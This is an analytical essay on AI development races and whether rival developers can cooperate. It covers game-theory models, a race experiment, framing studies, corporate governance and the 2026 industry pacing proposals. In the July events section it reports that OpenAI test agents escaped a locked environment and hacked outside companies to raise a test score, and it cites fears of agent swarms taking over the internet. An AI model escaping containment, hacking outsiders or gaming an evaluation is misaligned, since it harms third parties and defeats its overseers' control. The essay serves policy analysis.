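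*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers who copy whichever strategy does best. An unsafe developer moves s times as fast as a safe one, but with probability p it suffers a setback and loses its gains. When a large prize is close, a group of unsafe developers reaches it s times sooner but keeps it only 1 − p of the time, so safety is better for the group when p is above 1 − 1/s. But which strategy spreads depends on how each does against a rival. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, while a safe developer wins half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. Unsafe play therefore stands to win three half-prizes for every one that safe play wins, and safety spreads only when p is above a higher threshold, 1 − 1/(3s).

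If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the risk of a setback lies between them, every developer would be better off if all were safe, yet unsafe development takes over. Han and colleagues call this range the "dilemma zone" and say that it needs regulation. Below 33%, they argue, safety rules could do harm by slowing progress that is worth the risk. But they measure welfare only by the developers' payoffs. If outsiders are hurt too, safety becomes the better choice for everyone at risks well below 33%.

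In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance their technology at the same steady speed until each decides to stop, and a firm that stops cannot start again. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The risk of disaster depends on the more advanced firm's technology, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning from what they have built.

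One cautious company can change the outcome if each firm sees at once when the other stops and knows the other to be rational. At some level of technology, the danger is so great that a firm would stop even if its rival stood still and left it free to pull ahead. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and stop too, so neither goes further. Unlike in the worked example, the rival must stand to lose its own profits in a disaster and must learn of the stop in time to respond.

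The result weakens when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. The firm that stops first falls behind, and the danger continues, until its rival finds out. If the delay is long enough, neither firm would gain by stopping alone, so neither may ever stop, which would make disaster certain. It is also possible that both stop in time.

Fudenberg and Koh then add distrust by letting each firm suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. If the suspicion is strong, two rational firms race until disaster strikes. If trust is moderate, they may either stop at once or race to the end. Better monitoring can hurt at this level of trust, because a firm that expects to learn quickly that its rival has stopped is tempted to keep going until the news arrives. Monitoring makes stopping safe again only when it becomes very fast.

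In a second model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026), firms can slow down, pause and resume whenever they like. Safety research advances at its own constant rate, which is slower than a firm's top speed. There is no danger unless the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, and the danger grows as that gap widens. Fudenberg and Koh ask when two profit-seeking firms will voluntarily keep pace with safety research.

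Whether one cautious company can change the outcome depends on how the danger compares with the profit from going faster. In one illustration, a firm's own racing raises its profit at a rate of 2, its rival's racing lowers it at a rate of 1, and safety research moves at half the speed of racing.

- If the rate of disaster from racing is below 0.5, the firms race, since racing together pays each of them better than pacing together.
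- Between 0.5 and 1, the firms may settle into either racing or pacing. Both would be better off pacing, but if a firm expects its rival to race regardless, it does better to race as well.
- Above 1, permanent racing breaks down. The danger is so great that a leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never will.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier because a firm gains less by moving faster than the research. If safety research moved at nine tenths of racing speed, the thresholds would fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2.

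For the middle range of danger, Fudenberg and Koh calculate what a leader loses if it slows down to let its rival catch up but the rival keeps racing. For each unit of its initial profit, the leader's business is worth 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start, a loss of about 1.5%. A firm that cares only about profit will refuse that loss, but a firm that gives some weight to the public's losses might accept it. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that count any social losses would find pacing easier to sustain. A modest change of outlook could therefore be enough to persuade a leader to slow down when the danger is in this range and the labs themselves stand to lose from a disaster. However, the 1.5% comes from invented parameters and could be far larger in practice.

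Secrecy also makes pacing harder in this model. Developers use new models internally before releasing them, so a firm could race in private and build a lead before its rival knew. When the danger is in the middle range, a firm gains more by cheating as the delay between internal use and release grows, and beyond a certain length pacing collapses. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators report on their internal progress. When the danger is low, however, firms do not pace even with full openness.

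These proofs assume two firms that both know exactly how dangerous the technology is. Real developers disagree widely about that, and a firm that thinks the danger is low will race while a more worried rival holds back. In the models, firms also hold back only because they fear losing their own profits. That fits a catastrophe that would end the industry, but not fraud or fake images, which can hurt thousands of people without threatening any developer's survival. The worked example, which includes harm to outsiders, is a better guide to those harms.

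### Who in the supply chain underinvests?

Models of the AI race treat an AI company as if it served the public directly. But many companies rent a model from a developer and build their own products on it, so both the developer and the company renting the model could pay for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) examines which of them does.

In Tsoy's model, one developer supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use its AI to answer customers. The AI lowers the agencies' costs but sometimes misbehaves, for example by giving a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, which hurts the agency's reputation. Both the developer and the agencies can reduce such accidents by paying for more safety training. The developer first decides how much to spend. Each agency then negotiates its fee with the developer, adds its own safety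 training and competes for customers.

The agencies in Tsoy's model spend more on safety than would maximise the profits of the whole industry. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and wins business from the others, so each invests partly to get ahead of its rivals. Competition therefore raises safety in this model, whereas it lowers safety in the race models because they assume that being careful slows a racer down.

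The developer may spend too little on safety training because the training helps every agency at once, but the developer recovers only part of that value through the fees it negotiates. Suppose that the developer charges a flat subscription and captures half of the gains from each deal, that the agencies also pay for training, and that the benefit of the developer's training data to an agency grows with the square root of the quantity. By Tsoy's formulas, the developer then collects only a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. The agencies would be willing to pay it jointly to do more, but each one bargains alone, and none wants to pay for a benefit that its competitors will share.

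Tsoy also finds that a developer invests more in safety when it charges a flat subscription than when it charges by the token, because it keeps more of the gain. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage-based charges, which by Tsoy's account encourage less investment in safety.

A legal minimum for safety raises investment in the model, but a strict one cuts profits and may discourage companies from using AI or drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy also considers subsidizing the developer, which the state could partly fund by taxing the firms that benefit.

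Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and studies everyday errors that more training data can reduce. The main model has a single developer, so it leaves out the race between developers. It also assumes that the agencies bear the cost of accidents. Within those limits, it refines the earlier point that the market rewards only the safety that customers notice. It shows that a developer can provide too little of even that safety, although safety work would do the most good at that stage.

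### What people do when they play the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a race of this kind in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited paid volunteers online, matched them in pairs and asked each to act for a company competing for "technological supremacy". In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Choosing Safe moved a player forward 1 step, and choosing Unsafe moved them forward 1.5 steps.

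Choosing Unsafe also paid better in each round. Two Safe players received 1 unit each, and two Unsafe players received 2 each. When only one player chose Unsafe, that player received 2.4 units and the Safe player received 0.6. A race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so players could not plan for the last one. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

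Only the players were at risk. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Someone in the 60% group who played Unsafe half the time and won would face a 30% risk.

Of 471 recruits, 340 finished the experiment, and the main analysis covers 338 players in 172 pairs. The table gives the share of Unsafe choices from the second round onward. Its last two columns, calculated from the rules of the game, give a player's average earnings over nine rounds, the expected length of a race.

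| Maximum risk | Players | Unsafe choices | Units each if both always play Safe | Units each if both always play Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 59 | 7 |

At a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7 units each, compared with 59 each if both always chose Safe. Players in that group still chose Unsafe more than half the time. The rules help to explain why. Against a rival who always played Safe, a player could win the whole prize with a single Unsafe move in a nine-round race, and even in the most dangerous group that move carried a 10% risk of losing everything. The expected payoff was about 99 units, compared with 59 from playing Safe throughout.

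Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction that players would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. They also predicted that a player's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict Unsafe choices, and it did not. They added the 10% group later. Its players chose Unsafe about eight percentage points more often than the others, a difference that only just passed the usual test of statistical significance in the main sample.

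The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the strongest involved the rival's previous move. If a player had just chosen Safe, seeing the rival choose Unsafe nearly doubled the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next. This suggests that unsafe play spreads as players respond to their rivals, as one would expect if careful players give up when their rivals do not join them. The result is not settled, because the effect of the rival's move fell just short of statistical significance in the preregistered analysis.

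The evidence that players who fall behind take more risks, the idea behind the paper's title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This effect was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis, and barely (p = 0.048). It also seems to vanish, or reverse slightly, for players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival. The idea is plausible, but this experiment gives it weak support.

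Players in a laboratory also differ from companies. They risked a couple of pounds in a session of about twenty minutes, against one anonymous rival. A developer has a board, a reputation and regulators, and its rivals' decisions become public over months, often incompletely. Every player had a competitor, so Fernández Domingos and Han cannot tell how much of the unsafe play was due to competition. Some people might have chosen Unsafe for the extra payment even without a rival.

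Players in the game also could not hurt bystanders. The gambles measured how players felt about risks to their own money, not the weight w that a lab gives to other people's losses. The experiment therefore could not test whether people who care about those losses hold back when a rival does not.

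## Does a change of outlook alter behaviour when the payoffs stay the same?

A company that starts to describe AI as a shared system still has the same investors, customers and competitors. Whether the description changes a real company's behaviour is hard to test, but psychologists have tested something similar with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

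### One game, two names

In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had 48 male undergraduates at Stanford play seven rounds of a game, which they called the "Wall Street Game" for some students and the "Community Game" for others. The rules and payoffs were identical, but students in the Community Game were about twice as likely to cooperate. The name made a difference in the first round and over the game as a whole.

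Advisers who lived in the students' dormitories had predicted who would cooperate, but their predictions were useless. Liberman and colleagues then ran a five-round version with trainee pilots in the Israeli Air Force, calling it either the "Kommuna Game" or the "Bursa Game", after the Hebrew word for a stock exchange. The name again affected the pilots' choices, and their instructors' predictions again failed to show who would cooperate. Other people who heard the games described underestimated the effect of the name.

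Forty-eight students is a small sample, so "twice as likely" is a rough figure. Other experiments have produced mixed results. According to *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects*, players in a 1974 experiment cooperated more when the researchers called the game "international negotiations" than when they called it "economic bargaining". Ellingsen and colleagues (2012) found more cooperation in a "Community Game" than in a "Stock Market Game". But *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) reports that people contributed more under the name "Wall Street" in a repeated game where one player moved before the other.

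A subtler version of the idea failed to replicate. In 2003 Kay and Ross reported that, among 56 participants, those who had just read words about cooperation were more willing to cooperate. *Testing the effect of cooperative/competitive priming on the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Belaus, Reyna and Freidin, 2018) repeated this with 346 students in Argentina. Half unscrambled sentences containing cooperative words, and the other half unscrambled sentences containing competitive ones. On a five-point scale of what they intended to do, the two groups averaged 2.65 and 2.78, a gap that chance could easily produce. Some of the original materials no longer existed and had to be rebuilt. The result counts against hidden hints more than against a name that both players hear and know the other has heard.

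### What players expect of each other

That difference probably explains why a name has any effect. Many people will cooperate if they think the other player will, and "Community Game" gives both players a reason to think so. Ellingsen and colleagues tested this by changing the game. The name stopped mattering when only one of the two players controlled their own move, and when the players moved in turn, so that the second could see what the first had done. If the name had made people kinder, it should have done so in those versions too. The 2020 experiment also supports this explanation, since its odd result disappeared once the researchers accounted for what players expected of each other.

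If this explanation is right, the effect should fade when experience contradicts the expectation. In games where people pay into a common pot, contributions very consistently start at a moderate level and then fall over successive rounds (Kurzban et al., 2001). One explanation is that generous players cut back when they see others giving less. In prisoner's dilemmas with a known number of rounds, cooperation often lasts for a while and then breaks down near the end, according to FAO's *The possibility of co-operation*. The game's name still made a difference over seven rounds at Stanford, but AI companies have been competing for years.

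A single defector can do the same damage faster. In the AI race experiment, seeing a rival choose Unsafe nearly doubled a careful player's odds of choosing it next. With five developers instead of two, there are more chances for one to choose Unsafe and lead others to do the same.

High stakes should also weaken the effect of a name, because a player who trusts wrongly loses more, but the evidence for this is not entirely clear. Economists who analysed 117 games on a television show built around a similar choice found that the size of the prize made no significant difference to how people played. Those contestants played only once, however, whereas an AI company that loses a round has less money for the next.

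At Stanford, students with a reputation for selfishness responded to the game's name much as others did, contrary to predictions, which is a reason to doubt that everything depends on recruiting good people. But the students did not choose which game to play, whereas people do choose which company to join. A developer that pays in fast-growing shares will attract some who would have picked the Wall Street Game, and existing staff may then change what they expect of their colleagues.

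Liberman and colleagues had no stake in whether the students in their experiment cooperated, but a company can gain from calling AI a shared good. When a developer declares itself a steward of a shared technology, its competitors know that the announcement may help it win customers or delay regulation, so they have less reason to change what they expect of it.

### Purpose inside companies

Employees can judge their company by more than its announcements. *Corporate Purpose and Financial Performance* (Gartenberg, Prat and Serafeim, 2019) is the largest study of whether a sense of purpose within a company makes a difference. It used 456,666 survey responses from employees of 429 listed American companies, collected between 2006 and 2011. Four of the statements employees rated were about purpose, such as "My work has special meaning: this is not just a job". The study used employees' answers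 because earlier research had found that the values companies advertise on their websites do not predict results.

Purpose alone had no clear link with financial performance. Gartenberg and colleagues then used the rest of the survey to identify two kinds of purposeful company. In one, employees also described their workplace as friendly and fun, and these companies did no better than others. In the other, employees said that management had a clear view of where the company was going and made its expectations plain. Moving from the bottom tenth to the top tenth of companies on this combination of purpose and clarity was associated with a return on assets 3.8 percentage points higher, compared with an average return of 10%. Shares in the high-scoring companies also returned 6.9% a year more than investors would expect for their risk.

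Only the answers of middle managers and salaried professionals showed this link with performance. Senior executives reported the strongest sense of purpose, but its strength was not linked to performance, and neither were the answers of sales staff or hourly workers. Gartenberg and colleagues suggest that this is because the work of the middle ranks is hard to specify in a contract. A company can tie a chief executive's pay to the share price and a salesperson's to sales, but it has no good formula for paying someone to pass bad news upwards, which employees may do anyway if they believe in the work.

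Purpose may not have caused the better results. The companies had all applied for a place on *Fortune* magazine's list of the best employers, so they were probably better run than most. For companies as a whole, the link between purpose and return on assets disappeared after adjusting for the previous year's return, which could mean that success makes employees feel purposeful. Among the professionals, the link remained after the same adjustment.

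The finding matters for AI because much safety work falls to the same middle ranks. An engineer decides how hard to look for a flaw, and a manager decides whether to mention it a week before release. Outlook could change those choices without any change in pay. But Gartenberg and colleagues measured profits and share prices, not harm to outsiders. Their definition of purpose also covers any goal beyond profit, so being first to build a superhuman machine would count. A developer whose engineers all believe in its mission and know what to do next might simply build faster.

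### The Business Roundtable's pledge

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of the chief executives of large American companies, published a new statement on the purpose of a corporation. The association had previously held that corporations exist mainly to serve their shareholders (Bainbridge 2021). In the new statement, the chief executives of more than 180 companies promised to "deliver value to all of our stakeholders", listing customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. This was a very public change of outlook, and the executives' incentives did not change with it.

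In a 2020 article, *'Stakeholder' Capitalism Seems Mostly for Show*, Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School argued that a chief executive who meant to change a company's purpose would at least have consulted the board. Of the 48 companies that answered their enquiry, 47 said the board had not approved the decision to sign.

*Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (2022) then examined the companies' own documents. Many signatories had updated their governance guidelines since 2019, but they generally added nothing to improve the position of stakeholders, and most kept a commitment to put shareholders first. Their bylaws still centred on shareholders, and they continued to tie directors' pay to the share price. Most did not mention the statement in the reports they sent to shareholders before annual meetings. Shareholders submitted more than 40 proposals asking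 companies to put the statement into practice, but none of the companies accepted that the statement required any change.

The sale of a company is a harder test, because it is the directors' last chance to bargain for the people who depend on the company. *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain*, by Bebchuk, Tallarita and Kobi Kastiel, examines more than 100 sales to private equity firms in states whose laws explicitly let directors consider stakeholders' interests. The directors won higher prices for shareholders and often payments or jobs for executives, but they secured hardly any protection for workers, suppliers or communities. Many of these sales came before the 2019 pledge, so they do not test the pledge itself, but they show how directors acted when the law let them protect stakeholders and nothing rewarded them for it.

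Defenders of stakeholder governance have some evidence too. Dammann and Lawrence (2024) found that companies that had signed the statement were slightly more likely than other listed companies to leave Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Signatories also scored better, both when they signed and later, on a commercial index of how companies treat workers, communities and the environment. Defenders can also reply that signatories had no need to rewrite their documents, because American courts already give directors wide freedom to consider groups other than shareholders.

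Both replies are fair, but they do little to show that the pledge changed anything. If signatories already treated people better in 2019, the statement probably attracted companies of that kind. Many customers and governments were also demanding that companies leave Russia. The evidence fits the view that companies whose leaders are willing to sign such statements behave somewhat better, and that signing itself has little effect.

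The pledge also drew attacks from a group of state financial officers, who said the signatories had "assumed that they knew better" than the older view (SFOF, 2024). A company that had put nothing about the pledge in its bylaws could respond by no longer talking about it.

Few supporters of stakeholder governance expect it to be enough on its own. Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware's supreme court, treats changes inside companies as a supplement to outside regulation of how they use AI.

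### Amoral drift

Even if a company's owners sincerely care about harm to strangers, they may end up owning a company that ignores it. Hart and Zingales (2017) explain how this can happen in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* and call the process "amoral drift".

In their example, a company can make a profit of $100 without polluting, or $150 by causing $60 of pollution damage. The clean choice is better overall, because polluting yields only $90 once the damage is subtracted. A shareholder who gives harm to others a weight of λ, between 0 and 1, will vote for the clean choice if 60λ is more than the $50 of lost profit, that is, if λ is above 5/6. The two AI labs in the earlier example weighed harm to outsiders against profit in the same way.

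Now suppose that every shareholder passes this test and the company is clean, so its shares are worth $100 in total. A buyer who cares only about money offers $120 for the company and will take any shares that people wish to sell. The buyer adds that, after winning control, they will force out the remaining shareholders at a price equivalent to $110. (The offer prices are invented, but Hart and Zingales' argument works for any prices in that order between $100 and $150.)

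Each shareholder owns too little to affect the result, so none feels responsible for it. If the bid is going to fail, a shareholder gains by selling at $120 and buying the shares back at $100. If it is going to succeed, $120 is better than $110. Everyone therefore sells, and the buyer makes the company dirty and keeps $30, an outcome that all the shareholders would have voted against.

A buyer can make money by taking over a company that cares and stopping it from caring, but would lose money doing the reverse. Someone who wanted to clean up a dirty company would have to pay at least $150 for a business that would then earn $100.

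Hart and Zingales assume that people mind causing harm only when they feel responsible for the decision. They cite experiments in which between 10% and 25% of households did not answer the door when they knew that the visitor might be collecting for charity. ProMarket points out that whether the drift happens also depends on how shareholders reason. Shareholders who judge an action only by its consequences will sell, because one sale changes nothing. Those who follow Immanuel Kant and ask whether they could want everybody to act as they do have a reason to refuse. A change of moral outlook could therefore stop the drift if it led shareholders to reason as Kant did, but caring more about pollution would not be enough.

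American law has since made such bids much harder. Courts in Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, restrict offers that punish shareholders who hold out, and company boards can use a "poison pill" defence that in effect forces the bidder to win a vote. Hart and Zingales think some drift continues anyway because directors and fund managers wrongly believe the law obliges them to maximise the share price.

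### Asking the shareholders

The preferred remedy is to let shareholders vote on policy. A vote matters only if it is decisive, so each voter has to imagine that theirs might be, and the sense of responsibility returns. If more than half of the votes belong to people whose λ is above 5/6, the company stays clean. If most shareholders care only about profit, the vote changes nothing, because they will reject any proposal that would cost them money. A vote also stops managers from spending shareholders' money on causes that only the managers favour.

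For decades, American rules made such votes difficult. In 1951 a federal court let the bus company Greyhound exclude a shareholder's proposal to end racial segregation on its buses, ruling that this was not a proper subject for shareholders. Hart and Zingales write in *The New Corporate Governance* that shareholders now press companies on environmental and social questions far more often, sometimes for changes that may lower the share price.

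Hart and Zingales are less hopeful about the other ways to protect a company's purpose. A founder can write a mission into the company's charter, but judges rarely overrule directors' business decisions, and Hart and Zingales expect a vague mission to be even harder to enforce than a duty to make money. A board of like-minded people who choose their own successors works well for charitable foundations, but in a business it also protects incompetent managers.

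A shareholder vote does not remove the pressure from rivals. If a clean company has higher costs, a dirty competitor may take its customers and do the damage instead. Hart and Zingales leave open whether it is acceptable to do harm that others would otherwise do, a question that AI developers often answer in their own favour.

The theory also needs changes to fit AI companies. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that developers have protected their boards from ordinary shareholders while giving large stakes to staff and to the technology companies that supply their computing. These "superstakeholders" want profits as shareholders do, and they have more power than a vote would give them because the company cannot operate without them.

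One remedy in the chapter is to pay staff partly in shares and tie the number they receive to whether the company meets safety goals. This would give employees who care about safety a financial reason to act on it. But someone would have to measure safety, and such shares usually pay out after about three years, while the worst dangers could take much longer to appear.

### How sure must a careful company be?

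The example of the two AI labs gives a rough idea of what a shared outlook could achieve without any change in payoffs. If a Fast lab does one unit of harm for each unit of profit, and both labs give this harm a weight of 0.5, they may both be Careful or both go Fast, depending on what each expects of the other. If lab B is Careful, going Fast leaves lab A 10 worse off by its own values, because it gains 30 in profit but counts 40 for the harm. If B goes Fast, going Fast too leaves A 20 better off, because it gains 30 and counts only 10 for the extra harm.

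Let q be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will be Careful. Going Fast then changes A's position by

−10q + 20(1 − q) = 20 − 30q.

A will choose Careful only if this is negative, which means q must be above two thirds. If each lab thinks there is an even chance that the other will be careful, both will race. If something raises that estimate to three quarters, both will hold back. A name, a norm or a shared way of talking about AI could do this in principle, as the name "Community Game" seems to have done for the Stanford students.

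A change of outlook could not stop every pair of labs from racing. A lab that gives no weight to outside harm will race whatever it believes about its rival. If speed also brings each Fast lab 40 of new profit, even labs that give outside harm a weight of 0.5 will race. Such a lab, even if certain that its rival would hold back, would gain 70 by racing and count only 60 of harm.

A change of outlook can therefore alter behaviour by itself when both companies already care, when racing does not bring in too much new money, and when each has good reason to trust the other. Giving something up earns more trust than publishing a mission statement. Gartenberg and colleagues mention the American pharmacy chain CVS, which stopped selling cigarettes, a business worth billions of dollars, to show that it was serious about its customers' health. An AI developer could do something similar by holding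 back a finished model, if its competitors could see that it was finished.

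## Can rival AI companies act as joint stewards?

A developer that holds back a finished model makes a sacrifice alone, whereas Elinor Ostrom studied people who agreed on restraint together. Many economists had expected the users of a commons to ruin it unless a private owner or the state took charge, for the same reason that both labs in the worked example go Fast. Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users ran well by their own rules, some for centuries.

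### Fishing spots at Alanya

At Alanya, on Turkey's southern coast, about 100 fishers fought over the best places to set their nets. In the 1970s they listed the good spots, spaced far enough apart that no net blocked another. Each September they drew lots for a starting place, and each boat then moved along one spot a day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones. They needed no inspectors, because a fisher whose turn it was at the best spot would be there at dawn and see any intruder. At Bodrum, on the Aegean coast, larger trawlers and newcomers moved in, the fishers never agreed on rules, and competition wiped out the profits.

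Ostrom compared arrangements that lasted with ones that failed, and found that the lasting ones tended to share eight features:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more contribute more.
3. Most people who live under the rules can help to change them.
4. The people who monitor the resource are users themselves or answer to the users.
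5. Penalties start small and grow if someone keeps breaking the rules.
6. Users have a quick and cheap way to settle disputes.
7. Governments accept the users' right to organise.
8. In large systems, local groups sit inside wider ones, and each deals with problems of its own size.

Ostrom chose cases in which users could hurt one another but could not do much harm to outsiders. She also left out groups that could act as a cartel and push up prices. Frontier developers meet neither condition, so even a group of them with all eight features might serve its members without protecting the public.

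The companies would manage two shared resources, public trust and the time people have to understand one generation of models before a stronger one arrives. They first tried to do this in 2026.

### From the July letter to the November proposals

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped a locked environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI then paused its model training, and Sam Altman said that the industry "may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare.

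A week later, employees of several AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, including Dario Amodei's, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 a few days later (Willison, 2026). The signatories wanted the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The letter did not commit any company to slow down.

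By 12 September Amodei thought the time had come. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI was now helping to build its successors, which had made progress much faster since the summer. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents that misbehaved as OpenAI's had, but with greater abilities, could take over the whole internet. He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, the same access as an employee.
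- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach terms with authoritarian ones.

Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to the first step. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but said the details needed work.

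Governments were less welcoming. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. On 29 September, however, Trump unveiled a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. They promised internal controls, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them, but the accord does not limit how fast they develop AI.

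OpenAI suggested such a limit on 22 November. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and proposed that developers agree not to go below a certain level until they can understand and monitor their models better. On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for a US law, including compulsory testing and a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a much stronger model to help build the next one. A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits of their own, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026).

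### What Anthropic's own steps achieve

Amodei also announced several measures that Anthropic had taken alone. It had delayed pretraining, the long and costly first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment (how reliably it acts as people intend). For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research that makes later models more capable. Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and UA.News reports that more than 100 other employees are following.

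Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) explains that the estimate comes from the group's computer model of how AI research speeds up as AI takes over more of the work. The effect is small because Anthropic has not stopped its other research, so its staff and existing models can keep finding better methods during the delay. Lifland thinks dangerous capabilities are postponed by slightly longer than the model suggests.

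Amodei and Lifland can both be right because they measure different things. A six-week delay could make Anthropic lose its lead over a rival, yet give everyone else only a few more days to prepare.

The 14-day wait has a larger effect if a developer keeps to it for as long as AI research is speeding up. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, so their figures are not an independent check on Lifland's.

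| Wait before a new model helps with capabilities research | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (Lifland: 60 to 90) | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

Later milestones slip by more than the wait itself because part of the delay carries over from one generation of models to the next. But the gain stays modest because researchers can keep working with the last model that cleared its wait, which is only slightly worse. In September Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain "even an extra year or two", but even the 60-day wait gains only about four months. These figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and they depend on a model of something that has never happened before.

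The technology newsletter Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, doubts that Anthropic gave up much. Anthropic had already disclosed the training delay as a business risk in its October prospectus. It still put two new models on sale on 9 November, ten days before listing its shares. The share price rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, although some of the rise may have come from index funds, which had to buy the shares that day. One day's trading proves little, but it gives no sign that investors will punish a six-week delay.

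Anthropic's sacrifice earlier in the year was probably larger. It held back its Mythos model from February to June and, by Amodei's account, probably gave up much of a several-month lead. He said so publicly only in October, and a rival that does not know about a sacrifice has no reason to match it.

### Outsiders and open weights

Ostrom's first feature is a clear boundary around the group. The group of frontier AI companies is small, and most of their leaders met at the White House. But Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended and did not sign the accord. Backing the accord also has not kept Google from releasing four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's plan.

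Chinese developers are the outsiders who worry Americans most. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. They train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that others have already shown to work, and read published research. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to follow and would also slow somewhat. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, while longer delays before release might not shrink it at all.

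This helps the case for a slowdown of a few months. But Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, so a lead of 6 or 14 months would be too short. The AI Futures Project therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then seek an agreement with China. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

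Open-weight models blur the boundary further. A company can observe a waiting period before it publishes a model's weights, but afterwards it cannot stop anyone from using the model for capabilities research, just as Meta could not after LLaMA leaked. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the frontier, so for now they would make a slowdown less effective but not pointless. Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign a July letter supporting open weights. Anthropic says it has never asked for a ban on them, but it wants a crackdown on companies that copy its models by training on their outputs at industrial scale.

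### Watching one another

The fishers at Alanya could see each other's boats. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining, and nobody outside will see the work begin. The 14-day rule is just as hard to check, because it exempts safety research and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, this kind of secrecy can undo cooperation.

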